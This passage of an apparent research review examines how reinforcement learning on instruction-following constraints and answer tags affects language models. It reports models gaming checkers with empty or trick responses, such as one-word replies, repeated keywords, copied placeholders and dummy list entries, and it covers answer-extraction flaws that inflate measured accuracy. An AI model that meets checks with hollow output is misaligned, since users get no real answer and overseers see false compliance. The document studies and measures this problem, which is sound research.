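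Length is the easiest warning sign to measure, and it is most useful in combination with the reward. During training on IFTrain, Goldstein and colleagues tracked the share of responses that had fewer than 30 words but earned a reward of at least 0.8. It reached 28.5% by step 180 and 38% by step 390. With a reward that also scored content, it stayed at zero. However, a steady or growing average length is weak evidence that content is intact. The repetitive model in the likelihood experiment wrote 1,677 tokens per response, up from 485. Some short answers are also what the user wanted, as when an IFBench prompt asks for one of several given options and no explanation.

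### Accuracy depends on how the answer is extracted

To measure accuracy on mathematics problems, a program has to find the model's final answer in its text and compare it with the known answer. A small 2026 audit compared three common ways of finding that answer, using 500 solutions that Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct wrote to problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 read each solution to identify the answer the model had actually given. In a separate check on 50 solutions, its labels matched a person's 48 times, and both disagreements came from errors in the person's labels.

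By this standard, 140 of the 500 solutions were correct, or 28%. The three extractors would have reported quite different accuracies:

| Extractor | What it accepts | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | The right number anywhere in the text | 0.703 | 0.964 | 0.813 | 38.4% |
| Last number | The right number as the last one in the text | 0.962 | 0.914 | 0.938 | 26.6% |
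| Strict tag | The right number inside the answer tags | 0.957 | 0.314 | 0.473 | 9.2% |

The lenient extractor gives credit when the right number appears in the working but the model gives a different final answer. The strict extractor misses correct answers outside the tags. This ranking applies to one small model that often left out the tags. For a model that always used them, the strict extractor could be the most reliable.

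These errors matter most when the same function extracts answers, computes the reward and produces the reported metric, which is common in open training code. The strict-tag extractor, for example, found only 44 of the 140 correct answers. If it filled all three roles and training only taught the model to tag every answer, reported accuracy would rise from 9% to 28% without the model solving any more problems. Something close to this seems to have happened in a training run from the same project, where strict-tag accuracy rose from 10% to 27% while tag use rose from 42% to 89%.

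A judge-based reward can create the same circularity. Yoon and colleagues trained some models with a reward from a judge that used the same prompt as their evaluation. Those models generally got higher quality scores than models trained with CALIF, their likelihood-based method. The researchers consider this consistent with rewarding the metric directly.

Answer extraction can also bias a comparison between formats. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Lee and colleagues found that their extraction program systematically missed correct answers inside markup, which exaggerated the harm from formatting. When they replaced it with a language model that compared each response with the known answer, the measured loss shrank.

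### What the constraint costs any writer

Even a perfect measure of quality would not show how much of a loss was avoidable. Consider again the request for a tiramisu recipe in which no word may appear twice. Here is one that obeys:

> Whisk four yolks with sugar until pale. Fold in mascarpone. Dip ladyfingers briefly into cold espresso, layer them with the cream, dust cocoa on top, and chill overnight.

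A cook could work from this, but it leaves out nearly all the quantities. A normal recipe would repeat "grams", "add" and "the" many times. The single word "Tiramisu" also passes the checker but is useless to a cook.

Let $Q_{\text{free}}$ be the quality of a good answer without the constraint, $Q_{\text{best}}$ the quality of the best answer that obeys it, and $Q$ the quality of the response the model gave. Then

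$$Q_{\text{free}} - Q = (Q_{\text{free}} - Q_{\text{best}}) + (Q_{\text{best}} - Q)$$

The first bracket is the quality that any writer loses by obeying the constraint, and the second is the further loss that a better writer could have avoided. Suppose a judge gives the normal recipe 9, the short one 5 and the single word 1, and the short one is about as good as the constraint allows. A model that moves from the normal recipe to the short one loses four points by obeying, and one that moves to the single word loses another four that the constraint did not require.

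Comparing quality before and after training does not by itself separate the loss caused by the constraint from the loss caused by training. If the untrained model ignored the constraint and the trained one obeys it, quality falls even when the trained model writes the best recipe the constraint allows. Comparing only prompts where the model obeyed both before and after training excludes the loss from starting to obey, and in Yoon and colleagues' experiments quality fell on those prompts too.

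$Q_{\text{best}}$ is harder to find. A researcher could ask skilled writers for compliant answers, or sample many from a strong model and keep the best. Either method gives only a lower bound on $Q_{\text{best}}$, because a better compliant answer might exist.

### Frontier models with and without the constraint

Yoon and colleagues estimated the combined loss for leading models by giving them IFBench requests first without the constraints and then with them. They averaged ratings from three judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every model scored well without the constraints, so all of them could answer the requests, but every score fell when the constraints were added. The largest declines were among the models that complied most often. Models that complied more often also tended to have lower quality overall.

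In the most striking example, DeepSeek V4 Pro's answer to a request averaged 9.33 out of 10. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passed the checker but averaged 2.00. The constraint itself should cause almost no loss here, since an explanation can easily contain five numbers, so nearly all of the loss was avoidable. However, this is a single prompt chosen to illustrate the problem.

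This pattern matters in practice because compliance is often the only score people see. According to Yoon and colleagues, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, measures instruction following by IFBench compliance alone. A model that answers with only five numbers does as well in that ranking as one that explains the subject and includes five numbers.

The comparison across models cannot show that format training caused the loss, because some negative correlation between compliance and quality would appear even if every model wrote the best answer each constraint allowed. Suppose an unconstrained answer scores 9 and the best compliant one scores 6. A model that complies 40% of the time averages 7.8, while one that complies 80% of the time averages 6.6. The second model scores lower only because it complies more often. A judge that cannot see the constraint may also make the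 loss from complying look larger.

The models also differ in size, training data and many other respects. Yoon and colleagues note that models whose developers used reinforcement learning for instruction following tend to have high compliance but low quality. This fits the idea that the training lowered quality, but other choices by the same developers could have contributed. Stronger evidence requires comparing versions of the same model before and after format training.

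### Whether format requirements harm reasoning

Having to follow a format while working out an answer might also lower a model's answer quality, even without any format training. Researchers have debated this since 2024. They distinguish between asking for a format in the prompt and constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the format.

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu et al., 2024) compared ordinary text with JSON, XML and YAML on models of that time. The structured formats reduced accuracy on reasoning tasks, and stricter formats generally reduced it more. Llama 3 8B solved 75.1% of GSM8K problems in ordinary text, 64.7% when asked for JSON, and 48.9% when the prompt also specified the fields. But a strict format sometimes helped on classification tasks. Gemini 1.5 Flash became clearly better at choosing among 49 possible diseases, perhaps because the format ruled out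 invalid choices.

Some of the reasoning losses had simpler causes. In JSON mode, a setting that makes a model produce valid JSON, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer field before the reasoning field in every response to one task, so it gave its answer before working it out. Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 87.0% to 23.4% when the prompt specified the JSON fields, but 60% of its JSON answers could not be parsed. Tam and colleagues point out that parsing errors do not explain every loss, since GPT-3.5 Turbo lost accuracy with almost none. They also tested GPT-4o-mini with a newer system that enforced the fields. Its accuracy was within three points of its accuracy with ordinary text on all three reasoning tasks, and higher on one.

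In November 2024, .txt published a rebuttal, Kurt's *Say What You Mean*. The company makes tools for constrained decoding, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. Kurt found that one JSON prompt for Llama 3 8B included the instruction to "use the tool" but didn't mention JSON, the fields or any particular tool. With prompts that showed the required structure, constrained decoding did slightly better than free generation on all three tasks he reran. On the task of joining the last letters of four names, constrained decoding scored 77% and free generation scored 73%, a difference of about six questions out of 150.

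Kurt also rescored a set of the original plain-text outputs. A strict search pattern gave 35% accuracy, the language model that Tam and colleagues had used as a parser gave 57%, and a looser set of patterns gave 61%. He wrote the looser patterns after seeing which answers the strict one had missed, so the 61% is not neutral either. Still, changing only the scoring method moved accuracy by up to 26 points, which is more than many of the effects in dispute.

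Lee and colleagues measured the effect of asking for a format separately from the effect of enforcing it with constrained decoding. Six open-weight models averaged 61.5% on mathematics, science and logic questions when they answered freely. Asking for a format lowered this to 57.3%. Enforcing the format lowered it further to 55.7%, but raised the share of valid outputs from 56% to 92%. Most of the loss therefore came from asking for the format. Correct answers were most likely to turn wrong when the format made a response much shorter or much longer than the free version, which supports treating a large change in length as a warning sign.

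Much of the loss disappeared when a model first answered freely and then converted its answer to the required format. This improved accuracy significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and lowered it significantly in 2. Since the final output had the same format either way, the loss probably comes from reasoning and formatting at the same time. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) describes a similar method that works in a single pass, letting the model reason freely until it writes a trigger and only then enforcing the format. Its known weakness is that the model can write the trigger too early.

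Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give a proof that enforcing a format on the final answer cannot lower accuracy under certain conditions. Let $Y^*$ be the correct answer, and let $Z_t$ be the total probability that the model gives to permitted tokens at step $t$ of writing it. Blocking the other tokens rescales the remaining probabilities, so the chance of the correct answer becomes

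$$P_C(Y^*) = \frac{P(Y^*)}{\prod_t Z_t} \geq P(Y^*)$$

If a model gives the correct answer with probability 0.60 and, at one step, assigns probability 0.20 to tokens that break the format, blocking those tokens raises the probability of a correct answer to $0.60/0.80 = 0.75$. The proof assumes that the reasoning is already written and that the format permits the correct answer. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that accuracy can rise or fall if the format also restricts the reasoning.

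Their experiments are consistent with the proof. On the last-letter task, with Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning held fixed, constraining the step that extracts the answer raised accuracy from 60.7% to 66.1%. The constraints in this test also ruled out some invalid answers, so the gain is not purely an effect of format.

Lee and colleagues measured a small loss from constrained decoding, which seems to conflict with this result, but their test was different. They had models write their reasoning inside the enforced format. They also gave credit for correct answers in badly formatted output, while Nguyen and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it could not be extracted in the required format. Under Nguyen and colleagues' rule, enforcing the format can raise accuracy just by making correct answers extractable.

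Format constraints may hurt small models more. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that a model with fewer than 3 billion parameters may need to write out its intermediate steps, and that a rigid schema can force those steps into fields designed for software. The model can then give a wrong answer in valid JSON. Many experiments on format rewards use models of this size, so a prompt that asks for tags or JSON may lower accuracy before training starts. A researcher who compared a trained model's formatted answers with an untrained model's unconstrained answers would wrongly attribute that loss to training.

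The loss varies by model, and training may be able to remove it. When Lee and colleagues asked for a format without enforcing it, Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 1.2 points on average and Grok 4.1 Fast gained 2.5. Their developers have not published enough to show whether training on structured output explains these gains. GPT-5.4-nano also gained 2.5 points, but enforcing XML cut its accuracy on MATH-500 by 59 points, while enforcing JSON raised it by 2. In the XML answer field, it often wrote a placeholder about solving the problem and never solved it. Lee and colleagues suspect that its training on structured output focused on JSON and did not carry over to other formats.

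## Training on instruction-following constraints: what happened to the answers

When researchers rewarded models only for meeting constraints, compliance rose and the answers usually got worse. These experiments are the closest to a pure test of a format-only reward, because the training included no other task that could have changed the answers. But the losses varied widely, and some abilities barely changed.

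### More compliance, worse chat answers

Pyatkin and colleagues started from an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 assistant model, already trained on example answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers using direct preference optimisation (DPO). They trained it further with GRPO, sampling 16 responses to each prompt and rewarding each response only for the constraints it met.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Before | After |
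|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Constraints included in the training | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench | Constraints absent from the training | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | Answers to ordinary requests, compared by a judge | 33.5 | 21.3 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 84.3 | 83.2 |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions on academic subjects | 68.7 | 66.4 |
| BBH | Reasoning puzzles | 68.7 | 68.9 |

The IFBench score rose by 19 points, but the AlpacaEval score fell by 12, more than a third of its original value. Pyatkin and colleagues describe the harm to other benchmarks as slight, which is fair for mathematics, knowledge and reasoning but not for AlpacaEval. AlpacaEval's requests have no added constraints, so the drop cannot come from obeying them and instead shows that training on constraints changed how the model answered ordinary requests.

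GPT-4.1 also rated the untrained model's answers to IFEval and IFBench prompts higher than the trained model's, though obeying more constraints may account for some of the trained model's lower ratings.

The worst outputs are clearly poor answers. In the flower-shop problem, where the model printed keywords in bold over and over, the prompt had four constraints: at least 972 words, a list of keywords, the word "interview" at least five times, and at least six highlighted passages. Repeating the same five words in bold meets all four constraints but doesn't answer the question of how far to cut the price of a flower.

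Training on constraints does not always have this effect. Tulu 3 continued training from the same DPO model, using mathematics problems as well as constraints. The final model scored 34.5 on AlpacaEval, slightly above the starting point, but only 28.9 on IFBench. The two runs also differ in algorithm and set of constraints, so the comparison cannot show why the AlpacaEval score did not fall.

### The same pattern in five configurations

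Yoon and colleagues tested whether the decline was limited to one model. They used 95,373 prompts released by Pyatkin's team, each with one to five constraints. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B with and without thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and they also trained the same Tulu 3 DPO model. They made four passes over the data, or three for Qwen3-4B in thinking mode, with a KL coefficient of 0.001.

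Compliance rose and quality fell in every configuration. On average, compliance on IFBench rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, while GPT-5.6 Sol's rating of the answers fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. Because the scale starts at 1, this was about 44% of the largest possible drop. For Qwen3-1.7B without thinking, compliance rose from 22.2% to 41.4%, quality fell from 3.98 to 2.16, and the average response shrank from 485 tokens to 152.

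One prompt shows that at least some of this loss was avoidable. The prompt was to define preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads in a list with "!?!?" instead of bullet points. Before training, the model defined all four terms but left out the markers, and the judge scored its answer 5. After training, it wrote the markers and the four names but no definitions, and scored 1. A copy trained with a reward that also covered content wrote both the markers and the definitions, and scored 6.

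Yoon and colleagues also tested all five configurations on AdvancedIF, FollowBench and ComplexBench, the rubric benchmarks that score content as well as form. Only 14 of the 45 scores, nine per configuration, were higher after training.

| Configuration | Scores that rose, out of 9 | Change in ComplexBench usefulness | Change in ComplexBench format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | −10.16 | −0.25 |
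| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking | 3 | −3.95 | +3.63 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3 | −7.67 | +0.38 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 6 | −0.67 | +5.35 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 2 | −8.90 | +3.92 |

The count of 14 is a crude summary because a change of 0.01 counts the same as a change of ten points. The separate columns are more informative. Usefulness (whether an answer is helpful and factually right) fell in all five configurations. Four of the 14 gains were in the format score, which is closest to the training constraints.

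### Collapsing length and stock tricks

Goldstein and colleagues gave each response a reward of 1 if it met every constraint and 1/256 otherwise. Over the run, the median response length fell from 114 words to 18. By step 390, 38% of responses were very short and had high rewards, and that share was still growing.

Some of these responses have almost no content. One prompt asked for a chapter of an alternative history of the 1911–1912 revolution in China, without using any word more than four times. The model replied "China" and received the full reward. Another prompt asked how many solutions an equation has and required quotation marks nested three levels deep. The model wrote a long string of numbers that eventually reached 427, wrapped in layers of quotation marks. A monitor that only flagged short answers would have missed this response because it is long.

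The same model's benchmark scores fell surprisingly little. By step 180, IFBench had risen from 27.0% to 43.0%, while AdvancedIF had fallen from 39.2% to 37.4% and ComplexBench from 32.4% to 31.6%. The score rose by 2.8 points on LIFT-Bench, a benchmark by Goldstein and colleagues that asks for whole documents and mostly scores their body, including what the sections cover. A model that answered every prompt with one word would have scored close to zero on it. The model therefore seems to collapse on requests that resemble its training data but still write a document when given a detailed outline.

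Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *IFDecorator*, looked for shortcuts with trap instructions, which a model can satisfy in an obviously empty way. For example, an instruction might ask for a blog title inside double angle brackets and show a placeholder as an illustration. A model that copies the placeholder passes the format check without writing a title. A program can recognise such tricks, so this method needs no judge. They found four common ones:

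- copying a placeholder such as "[name]" instead of replacing it
- filling a list with dummy entries
- repeating one letter or word to reach a required count
- copying section markers without writing proper sections

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on only 3,625 prompts. When scripts supplied the whole reward, the model cheated on as many as 65.7% of the trap prompts during training. These prompts are designed to provoke cheating, so the figure does not estimate how often the model would cheat on ordinary prompts. The traps did not count toward the reward, so the model had learned tricks that it could use on new instructions.

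### Harder constraints do more harm

Yoon and colleagues divided IFBench into constraints on format, counts, sentences and words. Before training, the models complied least with the word constraints, such as never repeating a word or starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet. Training improved compliance most on these constraints, but it also lowered quality most and made the responses much shorter.

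In Pyatkin and colleagues' results, the Tulu 3 model passed 45.3% of the counting constraints but only 7.0% of the word constraints before training. Training raised these figures to 53.1% and 48.1%.

A low starting pass rate may be dangerous partly because of how GRPO calculates advantages. If 7% of responses pass, a group of eight contains at least one pass 44% of the time, and in about three quarters of those groups only one response passes. That response gets a large advantage of +2.65, and training makes the other seven less likely. If a word constraint is much easier to meet in one line than in a page, the single passing response will often be a stub. On an easier constraint, several responses pass, each gets a smaller advantage, and some of them are likely to be full answers.

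The constraints themselves must account for some of the loss in quality, since nobody can write a good recipe without repeating a word, but they probably don't account for all of it. Models that Yoon and colleagues trained with an additional content term complied better with every type of constraint while keeping quality near or above its original level. However, their compliance improved less overall, so they may have missed some constraints that could only be met with a large loss of quality.

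### Why selection cannot explain the whole loss

Yoon and colleagues grouped prompts by whether the model passed them before and after training. Quality fell by 2.05 points on prompts the model passed only after training. It also fell by 1.26 points on prompts the model passed both times, where the selection effect alone should cause no change.

This second fall does not seem to be an artifact of the method. It is large compared with its reported spread of 0.37. For the models trained with a content term, quality on prompts passed both times changed by only 0.01 points, so sampling a second answer does not by itself lower the rating.

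If the same 1.26-point shift affected the newly passed prompts, selection would account for the remaining 0.79 points of their decline. That split is only a guess, because the newly passed prompts were presumably harder and the shift towards stubs may have been stronger on them.

The published averages allow a further test, on prompts where the trained model failed. Overall quality fell by 1.55 points. Suppose the model still passed every prompt that it had passed before. Then 26.98% of prompts were old passes and 17.95% were new ones, and together they contribute

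$$0.2698 \times 1.26 + 0.1795 \times 2.05 \approx 0.71$$

points to the fall. The remaining 0.84 points must come from the 55% of prompts that the trained model failed, which means that quality dropped by about 1.5 points on those prompts. If the model had instead failed every prompt that it used to pass, the drop would be about 1.1 points. The true figure should lie between these two, although combining averages from five configurations makes the calculation approximate.

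Selecting passing answers over failing ones does not predict this drop either. Training on the constraints seems to have made the answers emptier even when this did not help them pass. Partial credit could explain some of it, because responses that met one of two constraints also received some reward. A more general explanation is that the models learned to write less, and did so even on prompts where this did not increase the reward.

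This is an inference from the published averages, and selection may still have started the process. If short responses passed more often on the training prompts, selection would have favoured them, and responses to the IFBench prompts could have become shorter too because the model uses the same weights for both. A cleaner test would sample many responses to the training prompts before and after training and compare the quality of those that pass. If the passing responses had become worse there too, selection within each prompt could not be the cause.

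### What the training left intact

The damage in Pyatkin and colleagues' experiment was not general. After training, the Tulu 3 model lost 1.1 points on GSM8K and 2.3 on MMLU, and gained 0.2 on BBH, so its ability to solve mathematics problems and recall facts was nearly unchanged.

The mathematics and knowledge benchmarks have questions with one right answer, so a short response can earn full marks. AlpacaEval and the judges' ratings depend much more on how fully a response deals with a request. The difference in results suggests that training mostly changed what the model included in its responses and had little effect on its knowledge. A developer who checked only the mathematics and knowledge benchmarks could miss the problem.

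The evidence of stability comes from a single model. Pyatkin and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 7B base model that scored only 15.3 on GSM8K and 26.0 on BBH afterwards, but there are no comparable scores from before the run.

Weak KL penalties are another reason for caution. Yoon and colleagues' main runs used a coefficient of 0.001, which hardly restrains the model. A stronger penalty preserved quality in their tests but left almost no gain in compliance. When Guo and colleagues added a KL penalty but no check on whether the response did what the user intended, models still fell for many of their traps.

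In *Tulu 3*, runs that drifted further from the original model usually had lower average benchmark scores, but in one experiment the run that drifted furthest had the highest average. A KL penalty limits this drift whether it makes the model better or worse.

### The effect of thinking first

Thinking mode seems to reduce the damage. In Yoon and colleagues' experiment, 9 of 18 rubric scores rose after training in thinking mode, compared with 5 of 27 without it. The contrast is clearest for Qwen3-4B, whose usefulness score fell by 0.67 points with thinking and 7.67 without. Its overall pass rate on AdvancedIF rose from 41.1% to 44.6% with thinking.

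Reasoning may help because the model can plan a full answer around the constraint. More of its sampled responses would then be both complete and compliant, so training could reinforce those instead of stubs. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, since the thinking runs used twice the learning rate and allowed responses four times as long.

Answer quality on IFBench fell even in the two configurations with thinking. A judge preferred answers from models trained with a content term over answers from these two configurations about 72% and 74% of the time, counting ties as half. Without thinking, the judge preferred the content-term models' answers between 79% and 83% of the time.

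NVIDIA's developers, by contrast, considered it safer to train with thinking switched off. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes models with 8 and 14 billion parameters that were trained on human preferences and then on following constraints. In early experiments, using a constraint checker as the only reward undid some of the gains from the preference training. The developers suspected that thinking mode would produce more low-quality responses that the checker would reward. For an 8-billion-parameter model that could answer in either mode, they therefore switched thinking off during constraint training.

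The losses in that model were small. Its IFEval score rose from 50.1 to 90.4 and its IFBench score from 24.5 to 40.5, while its score on ArenaHard, where a judge compares answers to difficult requests, fell from 90.1 to 88.0. However, the developers trained the model on constraints with thinking off and measured ArenaHard with it on. The result shows that little damage spread to thinking mode, but it doesn't measure the quality of answers with thinking off, the mode that the training changed directly.

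Yoon and colleagues trained and tested the same models in both modes, so their results are better evidence on this question than the hypothesis in *Nemotron-Cascade* about why one recipe worked. That hypothesis could still be right for models that have just had heavy training on human preferences, which none of the Qwen3 runs included as a separate stage.

Rewarding general quality can also reduce compliance with constraints. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, preference training raised the same model's ArenaHard score from 70.0 to 90.1 but lowered its IFEval score from 70.8 to 50.1. The paper attributes the drop partly to overlap between the training prompts and the IFEval prompts, and partly to a reward model that gave higher scores to qualities at odds with strict constraints.

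### Larger models and mixed training

The cleanest experiments all used models with at most 8 billion parameters. A larger model might more often produce full answers that also meet the constraint, which would give training better responses to reinforce. It is still unclear whether larger models lose less usefulness. Among the runs without thinking, Qwen3-4B lost less than Qwen3-1.7B, but the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model lost more than Qwen3-4B. Tulu 3 belongs to a different model family and had different earlier training, so size is only one possible reason for the difference.

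The most encouraging result at a larger scale comes from *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), the report on an earlier family of NVIDIA reasoning models. NVIDIA trained the two largest models (49 and 253 billion parameters) on prompts with one to ten constraints, with a constraint checker as the only source of reward. Scores rose on both instruction-following and reasoning benchmarks.

This run used fewer than 120 steps of 128 prompts each, or at most about 15,000 prompts. The four passes in Yoon and colleagues' experiment add up to about 381,000, roughly 25 times as many. Stopping early may have mattered as much as size. The benchmarks also help little here, because a reasoning test measures whether the answer is right and a constraint checker would give "China" full marks.

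More direct evidence from larger models comes from the Olmo 3 family, whose developers released versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Yoon and colleagues compared three such pairs on IFBench. In all three, the later version followed the constraints more often but gave worse answers. Its answers were also less likely given the request alone, the same pattern as in the small models.

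The developers' own figures for two instruction-tuned Olmo models point in the same direction:

| Model | IFBench before | IFBench after | AlpacaEval 2 before | AlpacaEval 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 29.3 | 32.3 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | 36.3 | 39.7 | 69.7 | 59.8 |

Even the larger model lost ten points on AlpacaEval. But constraint prompts made up only 22% of the training mixture for these models (38,000 of 171,950). Another 64,000 prompts were mathematics problems, and the 32B model's MATH score rose from 86.6 to 93.4. Learning to write mathematical solutions could also have changed its chat answers. The decline came despite almost 50,000 chat prompts on which an LLM judge rewarded good answers.

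A smaller experiment in *Olmo 3* tests the constraints apart from the rest of the training mixture. The developers started with a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that had learned only from examples. When they trained it on IFEval constraints alone, its AlpacaEval score fell as its IFEval score rose. With the full mixture, it reached a similar IFEval score and its AlpacaEval score stayed high. The developers attribute the difference to the judge's reward on the chat prompts.

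Neither run had a KL penalty. *Olmo 3* reports that training remained stable without one, but that stability may therefore depend on the mixture, with the other tasks partly replacing the penalty. The training rewards fit this explanation. Models trained on a single kind of task earned more reward on it than models trained on the mixture, but they did no better on the benchmarks. Some of the extra reward seems to have come from behaviour that was useful only for earning it.

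## Training on answer tags in mathematics: why accuracy sometimes rises and sometimes collapses

Rewarding a model only for marking its final answer has raised mathematics scores in several experiments and reduced them to nearly zero in another. Boxing or tagging a finished answer doesn't have to make the solution worse, so a large change in accuracy must come from the training or from how researchers measure accuracy.

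### Two opposite results

Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics. They rewarded one copy for correct answers and another only for well-formed ones. The average score on three sets of competition problems (MATH-500, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023) rose from 36.6 to 53.0 with the correctness reward and to 51.6 with the format-only reward. The format-only gain was 91% as large and required no answer key.

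A small 2026 experiment, part of the project that compared answer extractors, had the opposite result. It trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on 100 GSM8K problems and rewarded it for putting its answer between tags. Soon every response had the tags, but almost none had the right answer.

| | Accuracy rose | Accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct |
| Training problems | 7,500 or 17,000 | 100 |
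| Longest response allowed | 3,072 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Format compliance | 87.3% → 96.3% | 43.8% → 100% |
| Accuracy of sampled answers | 61.7% → 70.1% | 22.8% → 2.5% |

Most of the change came early in both experiments. Xin and colleagues report that the first 15 or so steps brought about 85% of the improvement, after which the format-only model levelled off. In the GSM8K run, 83% of the total fall in accuracy had occurred by step 20, when accuracy was 6.0%.

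Both curves flatten once nearly every response passes the format check and the advantages shrink to almost zero. The GSM8K experimenter blames the collapse on this saturation, arguing that the reward then no longer keeps accuracy from falling. Saturation can explain why accuracy never recovered, but not why it fell, because most of the drop happened while compliance was still rising.

### What the checkers accepted

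Xin and colleagues' checker looks for the LaTeX command that draws a box around an answer. It then uses SymPy, a symbolic mathematics library, to test whether the contents are valid mathematics. A fraction or an equation such as $x^2 + 12y = 1$ passes, while an empty box or the malformed expression "x +* 2" fails. The checker never compares the contents with the problem, so a boxed 7 earns the full reward on any question.

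GSM8K training rewarded models for wrapping the final answer in a pair of tags. The prompt asked for step-by-step working and gave an example with the number 42 inside the tags. Neither checker required any working, so a bare guess inside the tags would have passed both. Such a guess would be the mathematical equivalent of the one-word replies that models learned to give to writing constraints.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy did not collapse, although its responses kept getting shorter under the format-only reward. It seems to have lost mostly useless text. Before training, it often repeated itself and wrote many box commands in a row. Xin and colleagues measured the longest repeated passage in each response and found that most of this repetition disappeared within 15 training steps.

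### How much selection can explain

Some of the gain may be the selection effect, since rewarding the box favours responses that reach a final answer. The published figures for sampled answers on MATH-500 allow a rough estimate. Suppose that every response with a bad format also counted as wrong. The well-formed responses were then correct $61.7/87.3 = 70.7\%$ of the time before training. Raising compliance to 96.3% without changing the quality of the well-formed responses would give

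$$0.963 \times 70.7\% \approx 68.1\%$$

Accuracy rose 8.4 points to 70.1%, and selection could account for up to 6.4 of those points. This estimate treats all problems alike, and selection could account for more if the badly formatted responses were mostly to easy problems.

Results from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given examples, also point to selection. Xin and colleagues repeatedly sampled the model's own responses, kept those with the right format and fine-tuned the model on them. Accuracy reached 71.3%, slightly higher than with reinforcement learning on the format reward. Fine-tuning on a fixed set of correct worked solutions, written in a different style from the model's own, reached only 51.3%, well below the starting point.

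The gain looks much larger with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. On the same test, the greedy score rose 22 points, from 50.8% to 72.8%. The trained model scores about the same with either decoding method, but the untrained one scores 11 points lower with greedy decoding. Greedy decoding may make the untrained model more likely to get stuck repeating itself, which would also make training look more effective.

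### Eliciting an ability the model already had

Xin and colleagues conclude that the reward elicited an existing ability, meaning that training made the ability show up more often without teaching a new one. They tested this with pass@64, the share of problems for which at least one of 64 sampled responses is correct.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.3 | 94.0 | 92.8 |
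| Format only | 66.7 | 94.0 | 91.6 |
| Correct answers | 73.3 | 94.4 | 90.4 |

Format training hardly changed these figures. The untrained model could already solve nearly all the MATH-500 problems in at least one of 64 attempts, and training made it succeed more often on the first attempt. On the AIME set, which has only 30 problems, format-only training gained one problem and training on correct answers gained three, so training on correct answers may have taught the model something new.

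If elicitation is the main cause, the gain should depend on what a model can already do. Xin and colleagues repeated the experiment with five other models:

| Starting model | Before | Format only | Correct answers | Share of the gain from format only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 41.0 | 43.1 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 51.6 | 53.0 | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 62.6 | 64.5 | 77% |
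| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.2 | 13.1 | 100% |
| OctoThinker-8B, based on Llama 3.1 | 18.7 | 30.4 | 38.7 | 58% |
| Mathstral-7B, based on Mistral | 23.6 | 27.7 | 32.9 | 44% |

Format training accounts for a smaller share of the gain in the Llama and Mistral models. It raised Mathstral's MATH-500 score only from 51.4% to 52.0%, while training with correct answers raised it to 61.8%. DeepSeek-Math's starting average of 0.3 is implausibly low for a model built for mathematics, so most of its gain probably came from giving answers the scoring program could read.

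The shares also vary between experiments on the same model. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, rewarding correct answers led to a MATH-500 score 3.8 points higher than rewarding format alone in Xin and colleagues' runs. The gap was 7.4 points in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025).

Format training did not damage Qwen2.5-Math-7B's other skills. Its average score on three programming tests and one graduate-level science test rose from 36.2 to 42.7, while training on correct answers raised it to 37.8. Its score on one programming test rose from 52.4 to 62.2, although the training data contained only mathematics.

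### Rewarding length as well

To push the model past the plateau, Xin and colleagues added a reward for length. The combined reward is still format-only, since it takes no account of whether the answer is right. Let $x$ be the length of a response as a fraction of the maximum, and let $p$ be the preferred fraction, normally 0.5. The length reward is

$$R_l = \begin{cases} 1 - \left(1 - \dfrac{x}{p}\right)^2 & \text{if } 0 \le x \le p \\[2ex] 1 - 2\left(\dfrac{x-p}{1-p}\right)^2 & \text{if } p < x \le 1 \end{cases}$$

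A response at a quarter of the maximum length earns 0.75, one at half earns 1, one at three quarters earns 0.5, and one that reaches the limit earns −1. A well-formed answer adds another 1. A badly formatted response can earn at most 0, whatever its length.

With this reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 56.8, compared with 53.0 for training on correct answers. Its responses became shorter, then longer again, with more checking and more changes of approach. But the lead is uncertain, because a version of the reward with straight lines instead of curves, and the same peak and penalty at the limit, averaged 51.0, slightly below the format-only model. Other values of $p$ between 0.4 and 0.8 did better, averaging between 55.4 and 57.4.

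Xin and colleagues tried a simpler length reward that grew in direct proportion to length, together with a reward for correct answers. By step 54, 52.9% of responses were cut off at the length limit, and accuracy dropped sharply. Setting $p$ to 1, which removes the penalty for long responses, also made responses grow to the limit. Setting it to 0.1 made responses shrink, and accuracy rose briefly before declining.

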